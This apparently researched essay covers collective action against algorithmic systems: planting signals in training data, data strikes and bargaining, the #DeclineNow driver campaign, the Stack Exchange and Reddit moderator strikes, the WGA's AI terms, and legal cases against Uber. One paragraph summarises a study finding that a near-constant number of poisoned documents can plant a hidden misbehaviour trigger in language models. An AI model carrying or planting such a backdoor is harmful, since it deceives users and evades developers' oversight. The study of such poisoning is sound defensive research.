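Groups could avoid some of these clashes by telling each other their plans, though the company might find out too. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues derive guarantees that a group can calculate while knowing only part of what the others are doing (*A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, 2026). They checked the guarantees on artificial data and US Census data, not in a real campaign.

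### How the company's training method matters

Ben-Dov, Fawkes and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Learning Algorithms in Collective Action*, found that a collective's success depends heavily on how the company trains its classifier, so the same collective can affect two companies differently even if they have the same data. Standard training tends to favour simple patterns, which a collective can exploit. Some companies instead use fairness methods, which try to reduce errors for whichever group the classifier serves worst. With these methods, a larger collective is not always more powerful, according to Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Human Aspects of Machine Learning*, possibly because they emphasise badly predicted data only until there are enough examples to learn from.

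Privacy protection can also weaken a group. Differential privacy trains a model so that no single person's record can change the result much. The company limits how far each record can move the model at each step and adds random noise. *Crowding Out the Noise* (Solanki, Bhange and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects groups, using résumés, bank records and two sets of images. In all four, stronger privacy meant a group needed more members to succeed. At the strictest setting, one person's record could change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 2.7, apart from a tiny allowance.

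This privacy protection makes the company's model less accurate. Solanki and colleagues conclude that a company can't use privacy to block a determined group without making its own product uncompetitive. They found no specific evidence that any company had used privacy as an excuse to do this. The group's members may want the protection too, because weaker privacy makes it easier to find out who took part.

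### Whether any of this works on large language models

The résumé model had one narrow task and a fixed list of possible answers, whereas a modern chatbot writes open-ended text. The chatbot's developer also selects and filters its training data and trains it in several stages. User conversations may make up little or none of that data. All the methods above that alter training data fail if the company doesn't train on the altered data.

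A planted signal is also a poor way to get what most chatbot users want, which is a change to the rule itself. If nurses taught a chatbot to answer drug-dose questions that carried their signal, the nurses would have a workaround, but the chatbot would still refuse the same questions from everyone else.

Some evidence suggests that size alone doesn't protect a model from altered data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a security study of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, found that the number of altered documents needed to plant a hidden trigger for misbehavior hardly rose as the training data grew. This fits the formula, in which a very small group can succeed if almost nobody else uses its signal. But the study did not try to change how a model treats people in general, and its largest model was small by today's standards.

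Developers can make a group's task harder still by finding its signal and removing the documents that contain it before training. A signal works best when it is rare in ordinary data, but a rare signal is easy to notice when it suddenly appears in thousands of documents.

Recommendation systems are a more promising target, because they depend on a steady supply of new data about what people choose. In *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, Baumann (2025) studied listeners who coordinated edits to their playlists to promote a song by an emerging artist. The edits made an industry-scale recommender suggest the song more often. Changing a chatbot's rules would be a further step, but the result shows that the approach isn't limited to small classifiers.

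*Test-Time Collective Action* proposes that users work out together how to adjust what they submit to a model that has already been trained. It reports that a small group can make the results more accurate and fairer without retraining. Like the nurses' signal, this improves results for people who make the adjustment and leaves the model unchanged.

### Bargaining over data as a group

Journalists, researchers and artists can demand that an AI developer use their work only on terms they have agreed to. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue for making this demand collectively.

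The argument starts from an old problem in economics. Producing information costs money, but copying it costs almost nothing, so competition drives its price towards zero. Copyright, secrecy and public funding have kept people producing it anyway. AI weakens these protections by making it easier to extract value from public information, including the parts that copyright doesn't cover. More of the profit then goes to companies with the money to exploit information on a large scale, and the people who produce the information have less reason to continue.

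Vincent and colleagues want producers to form organisations that hold the rights to a large pool of data and negotiate for all of them. These could grow out of unions, professional bodies or online communities. They could ask for payment, limits on how the developer uses the data, or reports on that use. Chatbot users could pool their conversations and bargain in the same way. Instead of money, they might ask for longer notice before a developer retires a model. The paper argues for this arrangement but does not test it.

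Data owners can get more for their data by bargaining together. Suppose the archives of 100 local newspapers would be worth $10 million to a developer, and the archives of any n of them would be worth $10 million × √(n/100). The last newspaper to sign adds only about $50,000, because the developer already has 99 similar archives. If each newspaper negotiated as though the others had signed, they could get at most about $5 million in total, whereas together they could ask for up to $10 million.

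With the same numbers, the developer could break up the group by paying the first few newspapers generously to sign alone, since a single archive is worth up to $1 million to a developer that has none. Once 40 had signed, the other 60 together would add only about $3.7 million in value, or $61,000 each. The newspapers therefore need to agree before talks begin that none of them will sign separately.

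Producers in a specialised field have more leverage because the developer has fewer substitutes. For example, a developer can find English film reviews almost anywhere, but may have to deal with a single organisation to get medical records in a language spoken by two million people.

### Blocking sites and selling licences

A developer has little reason to pay for text it can collect for free. Vincent and colleagues therefore urge producers to block companies from training on their work without negotiating. Website owners can publish a file to ask crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to stay away. They can also refuse connections from crawlers or put their pages behind a login.

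None of these methods withholds data completely. A crawler can ignore the request, and other sites may hold copies of the same pages. A login is harder to get around, but it also keeps out search engines, archivists and readers who don't want an account. A newspaper that depends on search traffic could lose more from a strict block than it would earn from a licence.

Blocking protects new work better than old work, because the developer may already have the old work. For the same reason, a licence is most valuable when it provides something the developer can't already have, such as future news or a reliable record of corrections. Both sides also need some idea of what the data are worth. Vincent and colleagues call for better ways to measure how much particular data affect a model, since without them a group can't tell a good offer from a bad one.

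Licences can leave out the people who did the work. The owner of a discussion forum could sell its archive to a developer and keep all the money, even though unpaid members wrote every post. Members who want a share, or a say in how the developer uses their posts, would have to organise against the forum's owner first.

### When bargaining together looks like a cartel

Competition law usually stops independent businesses from agreeing on prices, so 100 newspapers that set a joint price for their archives may look like a cartel. Vincent and colleagues think fear of breaking the law could be enough to keep producers from organising. They ask regulators such as the US Federal Trade Commission to clarify what the law allows, or to create a "safe harbor", a set of conditions under which a group can legally bargain.

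Legal caution is reasonable because a powerful group of producers could demand prices that only the largest developers can pay, which would protect those developers from competition. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that organised labour can form harmful cartels too. They suggest that some pools of data could be open to everyone except the market leaders. That would help small developers, but somebody would have to decide which companies count as leaders and stop them from getting the data through a smaller partner.

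A safe harbour could also require a group to offer the same terms to every developer of a similar size and to let members leave after a fixed period. These conditions would make it harder for the group to exploit small developers or trap members, but it could still refuse to sell.

Vincent and colleagues consider ordinary regulation as an alternative and expect AI companies' political influence to limit it. But their proposal also relies on regulators, at least to settle the antitrust question, so it doesn't entirely avoid that influence.

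### Harm to other people

Withholding one's own data rarely wrongs anyone, although it can make a service worse for others. If most speakers of a small language stop correcting a translation tool, those who still need it will get worse translations.

Altering data is harder to defend than withholding it. If a planted signal makes a system tag people as web developers, an employer may interview some who can't do the job and overlook others who can. A campaign that promotes one musician's song takes recommendations away from other musicians. And if people change labels in a medical system, a patient who has never heard of the campaign could get the wrong treatment.

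Karan, Karahalios and colleagues object to calling everyone who does this an "attacker", because the word implies that the system is good for everybody and worth defending. Their objection is fair when a classifier discriminates by age. But they do not claim that all such action is beneficial, and people who want to discriminate can use the same techniques. Nobody outside the group has agreed to the change, and the members may not be able to predict its side effects, as the two groups with the confused signals discovered.

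Secrecy makes this worse and limits what the group can win. A company can't respond to a demand it doesn't know about, and other users can't object to a change they can't see. But if the group announces what it is doing, the company can look for the altered data and remove them. A strike can be public without this risk, since the company can't filter out data that people never gave it.

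## Withholding work

A delivery company notices within minutes when its drivers refuse orders, while a data strike may take months to affect a model. *Decline Now* (Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) traces drivers' and couriers' disputes over rules set in software back to the early 2010s, soon after Uber's launch, and notes that couriers struck against Deliveroo in London and Foodora in Turin in 2016. It also collects 30 cases in which people worked together to turn a platform's software to their advantage. In one, Amazon Flex drivers hung phones in trees to get offers that depended on location.

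These workers have good reason to study the software, because it determines which jobs they see and what each one pays. They also have leverage that chatbot users lack. If a driver refuses an order, the customer's dinner goes cold and the company may have to refund it, whereas a ChatGPT subscriber who stops sending messages but keeps paying saves OpenAI computing power.

A driver who refuses work loses income straight away, and the company can close their account. Drivers who break a strike also gain from it, because there are more orders left for them. The EU's Platform Work Directive is meant to give such workers more legal protection, but many still have only their right to refuse a job.

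### Refusing every order under $7

Dave Levy and Nikos Kanelopoulos, who delivered food for DoorDash in Pennsylvania, noticed that when one driver declined an order, the app offered it to another for slightly more. In October 2019 they started a Facebook group called #DeclineNow, which told drivers to refuse anything under $7. When Bloomberg News described the campaign in *DoorDash drivers game algorithm to increase pay* (2021), DoorDash's minimum was $3, the group had 40,000 members, and Levy was turning down about 99% of offers.

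No contract obliged drivers to accept offers, so they could decline them without breaking DoorDash's terms. The company discouraged declining by giving "Top Dasher" status to drivers who accepted at least 70% of offers, and by hiding part of the tip on some orders, which made it harder to tell which ones were worth taking. Some drivers ran an old version of the app that showed the full amount, according to Vice's *Organized DoorDash Drivers’ #DeclineNow Strategy Is Driving Up Their Pay*.

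The group's moderators also suspended members who questioned the $7 rule, and one former moderator claimed to have suspended hundreds. Some drivers objected that a single minimum made no sense across towns with different costs and numbers of orders. The moderators had a practical reason to be strict, because one driver who accepts a $4 order undoes the effect of everyone else's refusal. But the former moderator eventually left because the atmosphere had become toxic.

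### When refusing pays

Sigg and colleagues built a model of the campaign to find out when a driver gains by joining. It works as follows:

- One order arrives every minute, and N drivers compete for the orders. Each delivery keeps a driver busy for b minutes.
- The app first offers an order at r dollars, to an idle driver chosen at random. After each refusal it adds δ dollars and picks again, possibly choosing the same driver.
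- A share α of the drivers refuse anything below τ dollars. The others accept every offer.

The researchers set b at 30, r at $4, δ at $0.25 and τ at $7. An order therefore reaches $7 after 12 refusals, and a participant gets it only if all 13 offers go to participants. The chance of that is q¹³, where q is the share of idle drivers taking part. It is about 25% when q is 0.9 and one in 8,192 when q is 0.5.

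Each delivery costs the driver about $3.60 in fuel and wear, so a $4 order leaves 40 cents and a $7 order leaves $3.40. Suppose there are 30 drivers, just enough to carry every order, so whenever one finishes a delivery, nobody else is free. A participant can therefore refuse the next order 12 times and then take it at $7. At two deliveries an hour, participants clear $6.80 an hour and the others clear 80 cents.

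The table shows the model's results as the total number of drivers grows and half of them take part. The amounts are hourly earnings after costs. They are very low because the model includes only orders that start below $7, whereas real drivers also get better-paying ones.

| Number of drivers | Everyone, if there is no campaign | Drivers who take part | Drivers who accept everything |
|---|---|---|---|
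| 30 | $0.80 | $6.80 | $0.80 |
| 60 | $0.40 | About $0.90 | About $2.30 |
| 150 | $0.16 | Less than $0.01 | About $0.65 |

With 60 drivers, the campaign raises everyone's earnings, but those who stay out gain the most because they take orders whose pay the participants have already pushed up. Each participant therefore has a reason to leave the campaign. With 150 drivers, the 75 who accept everything can carry all the orders, so the participants get almost no work.

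Sigg and colleagues prove that the campaign always raises the average driver's earnings, however few join. But joining is certain to raise a driver's own earnings only when there are no more drivers than the orders require. When there are more, it does so only if the surplus is small and a large share of drivers take part. Surpluses are often large. The paper cites a study of an Asian city where 200 to 650 ride-hailing drivers competed for fewer than 75 jobs.

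One remedy is for participants to take turns. Suppose 120 of the 150 drivers join, and each works six hours a day. If they all work at the same time, they earn about 55 cents an hour in the model. If they split into four shifts of 30, only 60 drivers are on the road at once, including the 30 who never joined, and participants earn about 90 cents an hour. This assumes orders arrive evenly around the clock. In practice, some drivers would have to start at midnight, and the group would need a way to share the good hours fairly.

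The model also assumes that customers never cancel and that the company never changes its software, both of which favour the drivers. But it lets every idle driver compete for every order. When the researchers limited each order to ten drivers, as an app might if it considered only those nearby, a smaller share had to take part before joining paid. This fits the founders' belief that they didn't need many people in a fairly small market like theirs.

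### What happened to pay

The best-known figures come from Vice's report on an informal test by a Facebook group of drivers. Drivers who accepted every order earned $12.41 an hour before expenses, and drivers who picked their orders earned $21.15. Each figure covers a little over nine hours of work.

This is decent evidence that drivers can earn more by being choosy, but it doesn't show that the campaign raised anyone else's pay. A driver who declines a $3 order and takes a $10 one instead earns more even if no other driver has heard of #DeclineNow. To measure the campaign's effect, researchers would need to compare the first offers and final pay for similar orders in towns with many participants and towns with few. DoorDash has that data, but drivers see only the offers they receive. Bloomberg News concluded that there was no reliable way to measure the effect.

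New recruits make any gain hard to keep. Veena Dubal, a law professor who studies this kind of work, told Bloomberg News that companies pay bonuses to attract new drivers, who do not know about the campaign and accept whatever the app offers. In the model, recruiting hurts participants by increasing the surplus of drivers and reducing the share who refuse. The effect is the same even if a company recruits only because it is growing.

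### How delivery companies respond

Most research on these disputes relies on what workers say. *Algorithmic management and worker agency* (Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues, 2026) instead draws on interviews from 2023 and 2024 with 17 current and former managers from ten food and grocery delivery platforms.

The managers often struggled to notice what workers were doing. Some tricks took a week or two to show up in the data, and managers noticed others only after many couriers in a city had started using them. This is a problem for a campaign like #DeclineNow, which needs many participants to work but becomes easier to detect as it grows.

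Companies can change the software once they notice a tactic. One platform capped the fee for any order at £45 and set a 15-minute limit, after which it told the customer that no riders were available. The cap is far too high to stop drivers from holding out for $7, but the time limit could stop them if the fee rises slowly. The company also issued warnings and temporary blocks for conduct it considered gaming or fraud, and permanently blocked people who persisted. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that workers can end up helping to build the system that controls them, because each trick reveals a gap for the company to close.

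Strikes are harder to fix with code. "No automated system can fix it," one manager said of riders who had decided together to stop working. Companies can still limit the disruption. When too few riders are available, one platform's software removes restaurants from the app to prevent orders it can't deliver. The same company freezes software updates during strikes, partly so that the press won't blame riders for an unrelated breakdown.

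One manager estimated that a strike just before Valentine's Day had cost the company about "13k", which he called "peanuts". He thought the real danger was to the company's reputation with investors. Managers have some reason to play down strikes' effects, and 17 people can't represent the whole industry. But if that figure is typical, a short strike by a minority of couriers hurts the company mainly through publicity. It also gives the company a reason to negotiate, and some managers said their companies had become more willing to meet riders' representatives.

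### The Stack Exchange strike

Unpaid workers can strike too. Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites, including its largest, Stack Overflow, which is for programmers. Volunteers write the answers and elect moderators from among themselves. After ChatGPT came out, moderators began removing large numbers of unreliable AI-written answers. On 29 May 2023, the company that runs the network privately told them to stop suspending people on suspicion of using AI. The next day it published a policy that differed from the private one.

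A moderators' strike began on 5 June. *AI Didn't Start the Fire* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs it from 2,070 public messages and 14 interviews. Moderators planned in a private chat channel, then published an open letter and asked ordinary users to stop contributing as well. They later elected representatives to negotiate. Only about a fifth of the network's moderators (113 of 538) had signed the letter early on, according to DevClass, but one moderator explained that those on Stack Overflow had more leverage because work piles up much faster there than on smaller sites. Volunteers also switched off a tool that caught spam across the network.

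The strikers wanted the company to withdraw the policy and consult them before making major changes. They soon added a third demand because the company had stopped publishing its "data dump", a free copy of everything users had written, while it made plans to charge AI developers for access.

The two sides reached an agreement on 2 August. Stack Exchange rescinded the policy, apologised, and let moderators remove AI-written posts again. If staff question a removal, the moderator has to point to one strong sign of AI writing or several weak ones. The list of signs is secret at the moderators' request because people could use it to avoid detection. Moderators and staff were to write the permanent policy together.

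The data dump had already returned on 14 June, but the company partly reversed that concession in July 2024, when it moved the files behind a login and made people agree not to use them to train large language models, according to Archive Team's *Stack Exchange*. By then it had announced AI partnerships with Google and OpenAI, heise online reported in *Stack Exchange restricts data access for generative AI*.

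Wu and colleagues argue that AI set off the strike but did not cause it alone. Moderators had distrusted the company since 2019, when it dismissed a popular moderator without a clear explanation. One former moderator thought the same AI policy would not have led to a strike in 2015. Some contributors left for Codidact, a non-profit alternative, but most stayed where the readers and the old answers were. A former moderator who had helped to set up a new site said that communities fragment rather than migrate.

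### Why Reddit's moderators lost

In April 2023, Reddit announced that it would start charging outside apps to use its API, which threatened some apps that many moderators relied on. In protest, moderators made almost 7,000 forums private on 12 June, according to *Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions* (2025). Many had planned to close for only 48 hours, but some closures continued on and off through June.

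Reddit kept the charges. It also replaced moderators who refused to reopen large forums, according to *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024).

The main difference was probably what each company would have lost by giving in. Stack Exchange could drop its policy on AI-written answers without losing much, and doing so may even have protected the quality of what it sold. Reddit would have had to give up a new source of income. *Reddit Rehab* (2025) reports that the company sold AI developers access to its data in deals worth more than $200 million over three years. Reddit probably also made money from people who moved to its official app, because the outside apps did not show its advertisements. Stack Exchange's record supports this explanation. The company kept its concession on moderation but later restricted the data dump, which competed with something it wanted to sell.

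Reddit's moderators closed their forums, but the company could take back control and appoint someone else to run them. Stack Exchange's moderators instead stopped working and let spam pile up. The company could have dismissed them, but it would still have had to find people willing and able to judge thousands of technical posts. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that the work of Reddit's moderators was worth at least $3.4 million in 2020. That is a low estimate, and replacing experienced people costs more than their hourly wage, but the figure helps explain why Reddit was willing to risk losing some of them.

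Leaving Reddit was not much of a threat either. Reddit had 73 million daily users, while Lemmy, a small alternative, grew from 1,385 active users to almost 69,000 between June and July 2023, then shrank to about 32,000.

Having negotiators may also have mattered. Stack Exchange's moderators had elected representatives who could accept an offer, while thousands of Reddit forums each had to decide when to reopen. But we can't tell from two strikes how much each difference contributed.

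It is also unclear how far Reddit's moderators spoke for their members. Existing moderators or the company choose new moderators, and Smith and Hill point out that volunteer moderators vary in how well they represent their communities. When moderators close a forum, they also shut out members who never agreed to the protest. Some moderators asked members to vote first, which gives a shutdown a better claim to members' support.

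### What Hollywood's writers won

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union for film and television writers, has something that neither group of moderators had: a contract that covers the major studios. In May 2023 its members went on strike, with AI among their grievances. Before the strike, the studios had offered only annual meetings to discuss new technology. Writers went back to work on 27 September with enforceable limits on AI:

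- AI cannot count as a writer, so a studio cannot use AI-written material to reduce a writer's credit or pay.
- A writer can choose to use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio cannot require it, as GameSpot's *Everything Hollywood Writers Got In Their New Contract* explains.
- A studio must tell a writer if any material it hands over was written by AI.
- The union can challenge the use of writers' existing work to train AI, according to DLA Piper (2023).

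The last of these left the question of training open, because the right to bring a challenge does not guarantee winning it.

In 2026 the union and the studios reached a new deal after about three weeks of talks and without a strike, which Fortune (2026) called a surprise. According to the WGA summary, the agreement keeps all the AI protections from 2023 and adds one that requires a studio to notify the union in writing if it licenses writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system. The union can then ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers.

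This is a modest gain. The union will know when a studio sells a licence, but the summary doesn't mention a right to block the sale or a guaranteed share of the money. The clause also covers only what studios license, not what AI developers collect without permission. The union's priority in 2026 was its health fund, which was short of money partly because there were fewer writing jobs. A union whose members are short of work has less leverage, so keeping the 2023 terms was an achievement. The new agreement runs until May 2030, which is a long time to wait if AI changes the industry again.

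The contract binds studios, not the companies that train the models. A writer can refuse to use ChatGPT on a script, but has no say over how ChatGPT behaves. Other groups could copy this approach. Nurses, for example, could bargain with a hospital over how it uses a chatbot, even if the developer will not talk to them.

### The people who make the models

Developers rely on data labellers, who write example answers, compare a model's replies and mark harmful text. If enough of them stopped working, the developer would have less data to train its next model on. But many work for contractors in other countries and may not know whose model they are training, and the contractors can usually replace them. They face the same problem as the 75 DoorDash drivers in the largest market. Sigg and colleagues cite an estimate of roughly 90% oversupply of workers on the freelancing site Upwork.

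Labellers have therefore put much of their effort into organising and sharing information. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small online tasks, use a forum called Turkopticon to rate the people who post tasks, so that others can avoid those who pay badly. In 2023 more than 150 workers in Nairobi, some of whom had labelled data for ChatGPT, voted to form a union. Specialists, such as doctors who check medical answers in Swahili, are harder to replace.

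Researchers and engineers at AI labs are even harder to replace, at least until AI can do more of their work. A hundred researchers who left together could delay a model and take what they know to a rival. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board brought back Sam Altman. The threat was credible because Microsoft had offered them jobs, and Altman returned within days.

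The staff letter of February 2026, one of several pressures on OpenAI during the Pentagon dispute, was milder. Signing a letter expresses an objection without withholding work, but managers know that people who sign may later resign or turn down a project. Even valuable staff can lose a dispute once the company has committed to a customer, as Google's employees did over the Nimbus contract.

### When workers and users want the same thing

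Workers and users often both want a better product. Stack Overflow's readers and moderators both want correct answers. A labeller with enough time to read each reply will probably produce better training data than one who has to rush. Workers can also ask users for help, as Instacart's shoppers did in 2021 when they urged customers to delete the company's app.

On other questions, their interests conflict. If #DeclineNow succeeds, DoorDash may pass the cost on to customers, and the company says that coordinated declining slows deliveries. Stack Exchange's management worried that moderators were driving away newcomers who used AI to help write their answers. These newcomers, some of whom may have had good answers but poor English, were not represented in the negotiations.

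Employees of AI labs are especially uncertain allies. Many own shares, so a rule that costs the company money may also cost them. OpenAI's employees had a financial interest in Altman's return because the crisis over his firing threatened a planned sale of their shares. Lab employees may also disagree with users for reasons unrelated to money. The #keep4o campaigners, for example, wanted to save a model that at least one OpenAI employee hoped would soon be shut down.

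But staff can speak up for people a boycott would overlook, as the employees who objected to mass surveillance did. They also know things outsiders can't find out, such as how often a model has harmed someone or whether the company has quietly changed a filter. An employee who won't support a campaign's demand may still press the company to publish that information.

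## Using courts, regulators and binding agreements

A court can order a company to publish how often its system harms people, while employees can only press it to do so. The law can also set a deadline for answering a complaint and impose a remedy the company would never have offered.

In the game between users and a developer, a lawsuit adds an expected loss that the developer can avoid by dropping the rule. Suppose the rule is worth 1 to the developer, and a group has a 40% chance of winning a case that would make the developer lose 3. The expected loss from keeping the rule is then 1.2, so the developer does better to drop it, even if L is zero and nobody can leave. Law is therefore especially useful to affected non-users and to people who would lose too much by quitting.

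Marciniak (2026) argues in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that people's rights are most at risk when a service matters to their economic or social life, its provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque and nobody can get them reviewed. Many ride-hailing drivers are in this position, and they have brought some of the most informative cases so far.

### Who can sue for a group

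Most legal rights belong to individuals, so a group needs somebody who is allowed to act for all its members. The main routes in the EU and the United States are these:

| Route | Who acts | What it can achieve | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 80 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | A non-profit that people have authorised | Complaints to regulators and claims in court | National law decides whether it can claim compensation or act without authorisation |
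| EU Representative Actions Directive | A body that a member state has approved to represent consumers | Orders to stop a practice, refunds and compensation | Covers consumers, not people acting in their trade or business |
| US class action | One or more members, once a judge accepts them as representatives | Damages or an order covering the whole class | Members' claims must have enough in common |
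| US state attorney general | The state's chief legal officer | Penalties, refunds and orders | The attorney general chooses the cases |

Under the Representative Actions Directive, an approved body can seek an order against a practice without proving that any particular consumer lost money. But a freelance courier is not a consumer, so platform workers have to rely on other laws.

Class actions make small claims worth bringing. A subscriber who loses $60 because a company broke its terms won't hire a lawyer, but a million such subscribers have a $60 million claim. In a US class action for damages, affected subscribers usually belong to the class unless they opt out.

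Many US contracts have an arbitration clause that sends each customer's dispute to a private arbitrator and bars group claims. The Supreme Court upheld such a clause in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011). OpenAI's 2025 terms had one for US users, who could opt out within 30 days of opening an account. Organisers should check the terms early, because most members will have missed a deadline like that by the time they have a complaint. EU law, by contrast, treats many compulsory arbitration clauses in consumer contracts as potentially unfair.

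A large group can sometimes use a company's arbitration clause against it by filing many individual claims at once. In 2020 a federal judge ordered DoorDash to arbitrate the claims of 5,010 couriers individually, as its contract required, which meant about $9.5 million in fees for the company. Some companies have since rewritten their clauses to process similar claims in batches. State attorneys general are not bound by these clauses because they never signed the contracts.

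### What the drivers won in Amsterdam

Uber runs its European business from Amsterdam, so drivers from other countries have taken it to court there. According to TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*, members of the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU) in Britain and a driver based in Portugal sued Uber and its rival Ola with the support of Worker Info Exchange. On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled largely for the drivers in three linked cases.

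In two of them, drivers asked how Uber's software matched them with passengers and set fares, and how Ola's software calculated the "fraud probability score" it gave each driver. WageIndicator's *April 2023* says that Uber had given only a general description of the data involved, in a PDF. In the third case, Uber had closed drivers' accounts for alleged fraud without speaking to them.

The drivers relied on Article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles people to useful information about the logic behind automated decisions. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) explains that the court required the companies to disclose, at an aggregated level, the factors the software considered and how much weight each carried, in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons for a decision. Uber might have to say, for example, that cancelled trips counted for more than passenger complaints, but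 it would not have to publish its code. The companies objected that this would expose trade secrets. The court replied that they could protect their secrets by withholding some details, and that refusing to disclose anything was neither necessary nor proportionate.

The court also limited the right to decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect a person. Metikoš criticises this limit because software can play a crucial part in a decision that a human formally makes. Austria's data protection authority had interpreted the same legal article more broadly in 2020.

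Uber could therefore have avoided explaining the account closures to the drivers by showing that a person had decided on them. It said that staff in Kraków had investigated each case. A lower court accepted this, but according to Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers, the appeal court found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act". WageIndicator adds that the court had no example of the staff contacting a driver after a temporary block and using that conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent.

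### What Uber disclosed and whether it changed

The court gave Uber a month to comply. Six months later, a lower court found that Uber still had not properly explained the automated dismissal of two drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal. The judge ordered Uber to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). At that daily rate, another year's delay would have cost about €1.5 million, or 0.003% of Uber's 2025 turnover. A company that values secrecy more than that might pay rather than explain its automated decisions.

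A complaint to a regulator led to much larger penalties. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to CNIL, France's data protection authority, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the Dutch authority took over the investigation because of Uber's base in Amsterdam, and fined the company €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly, €290 million in 2024 for sending their data outside the EU, and €824.99 million in August 2026 for suspending or closing accounts automatically.

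The last fine covers Uber's conduct between 2018 and 2022. IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) reports that Uber plans to appeal. Uber says it stopped these practices years ago and now has people review such decisions. Uber also said that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. If Uber's account is right, it changed the practice well before the fine. The drivers' complaint and lawsuits may have prompted the change, or the general risk of a large penalty may have. The case is better evidence that drivers can force an investigation than that the fine changed Uber's behaviour. The fine also doesn't compensate the drivers, since the money goes to the state.

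Uber's software still sets drivers' pay, and drivers are now contesting that too. In September, Booth (2026) reported the new case in *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*. A Dutch foundation, WIE International, wants to represent everyone who has driven for Uber in any of seven countries, including the UK, since December 2020. In its summary of the claim, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, WIE International argues that Uber unlawfully lets software decide which trips drivers are offered and what they earn. The foundation wants Uber to stop this practice, compensate drivers and destroy the personal data it used for these systems.

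The evidence on pay comes from trip records that drivers obtained through access requests. Oxera, an economics consultancy working for the foundation, estimated that 48% of the drivers in the Dutch data were earning less per hour, by an average of €7,508 a year. In the UK data, 66.7% had lost an average of £5,337. These estimates are preliminary, and drivers who request their data may be more likely to have lost money, as with the Shipt workers who sent in screenshots. The foundation must also show that the software caused the losses, rather than weaker demand or competition from other drivers.

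A group that wants a trained system changed or deleted should ask for that explicitly, because destroying the data may not be enough.

### From individual rights to a shared remedy

The book chapter *Data Subject Rights as a Tool for Platform Worker Resistance* treats the Amsterdam cases as a prime example of workers using data rights unconventionally, and places these individual rights within a wider workers' movement. Each driver can ask only for their own records, but an organisation can combine drivers' records to look for a pattern.

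Experts on AI regulation see the same gap between individual rights and collective problems. *Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 14 of them in Europe about how people can understand and challenge public-sector AI. The interviewees considered a case in which a French agency's software had flagged a welfare claimant for possible fraud, first as the claimant and then as the agency. They thought that individual challenges mainly serve the person who brings them and are less likely to change the system. They considered class actions and similar methods better suited to contesting patterns of decisions, but underexplored in EU law.

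Schmude and colleagues also distinguish an explanation of how a system works from a justification of its use. The factors and weights in the Amsterdam ruling are an explanation. A driver might learn from them that cancelled trips raised a fraud score, but not why anyone should lose their livelihood for cancelling trips. A group that wants to change the rule also has to argue that it is unjustified, and a right to information doesn't provide that argument.

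One interviewee worried that agencies offering proper explanations and appeals would be "submerged" by requests. A collective case could reduce that burden by settling a common question once. These are experts' opinions, partly from people in the researchers' own networks, and the study did not compare the results of individual and collective challenges. But the Uber cases also suggest that collective challenges can be useful, since the drivers' individual requests supplied the evidence for a claim on behalf of drivers in seven countries.

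### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, deals with the drivers' problem more directly. It covers software that helps people make decisions as well as software that decides alone, so a company can't avoid its duties by adding a human who approves whatever the system recommends. Platforms must:

- tell workers and their representatives which automated systems monitor them or affect decisions about them, and the main factors those systems consider
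- avoid processing data about workers' emotional or psychological state
- have a human make any decision to suspend or close an account
- explain such decisions in writing, and answer a request for review within two weeks

Workers' representatives can also call in an expert to examine the systems. If a platform has more than 250 workers in a country, it has to pay the expert's reasonable costs. This would have helped the Shipt workers, who needed outside researchers to reconstruct their pay.

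A directive needs national laws to put it into effect, and most governments are late. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026) reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the 2 December 2026 deadline. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had put parts of the directive into law, while Malta and Cyprus already had rules on platform workers' employment status. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026) also reports unions' warnings that some governments plan to weaken existing labour laws.

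A courier in a country that missed the deadline generally can't sue a platform under the directive itself, though the GDPR still applies. The European Commission can take late governments to court, but it starts by sending them a letter. In September it sent such letters over several other directives and gave governments two months to reply, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026). The directive may eventually give drivers stronger rights than the Amsterdam court did, but most drivers can't use them yet.

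### Complaints and explanations under the AI Act

Article 85 of the EU's AI Act, which has a start date of 2 August 2026, lets any person or organisation with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act complain to a national market surveillance authority, the regulator that checks whether products follow the rules. A group doesn't have to prove that it suffered harm. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act doesn't guarantee the group a ruling or compensation.

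Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk AI system to help make a decision that seriously affects them. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right in the Amsterdam cases, this one can apply even if a human made the final decision. A rejected job applicant would send the request to the employer, not to the company that built the screening software.

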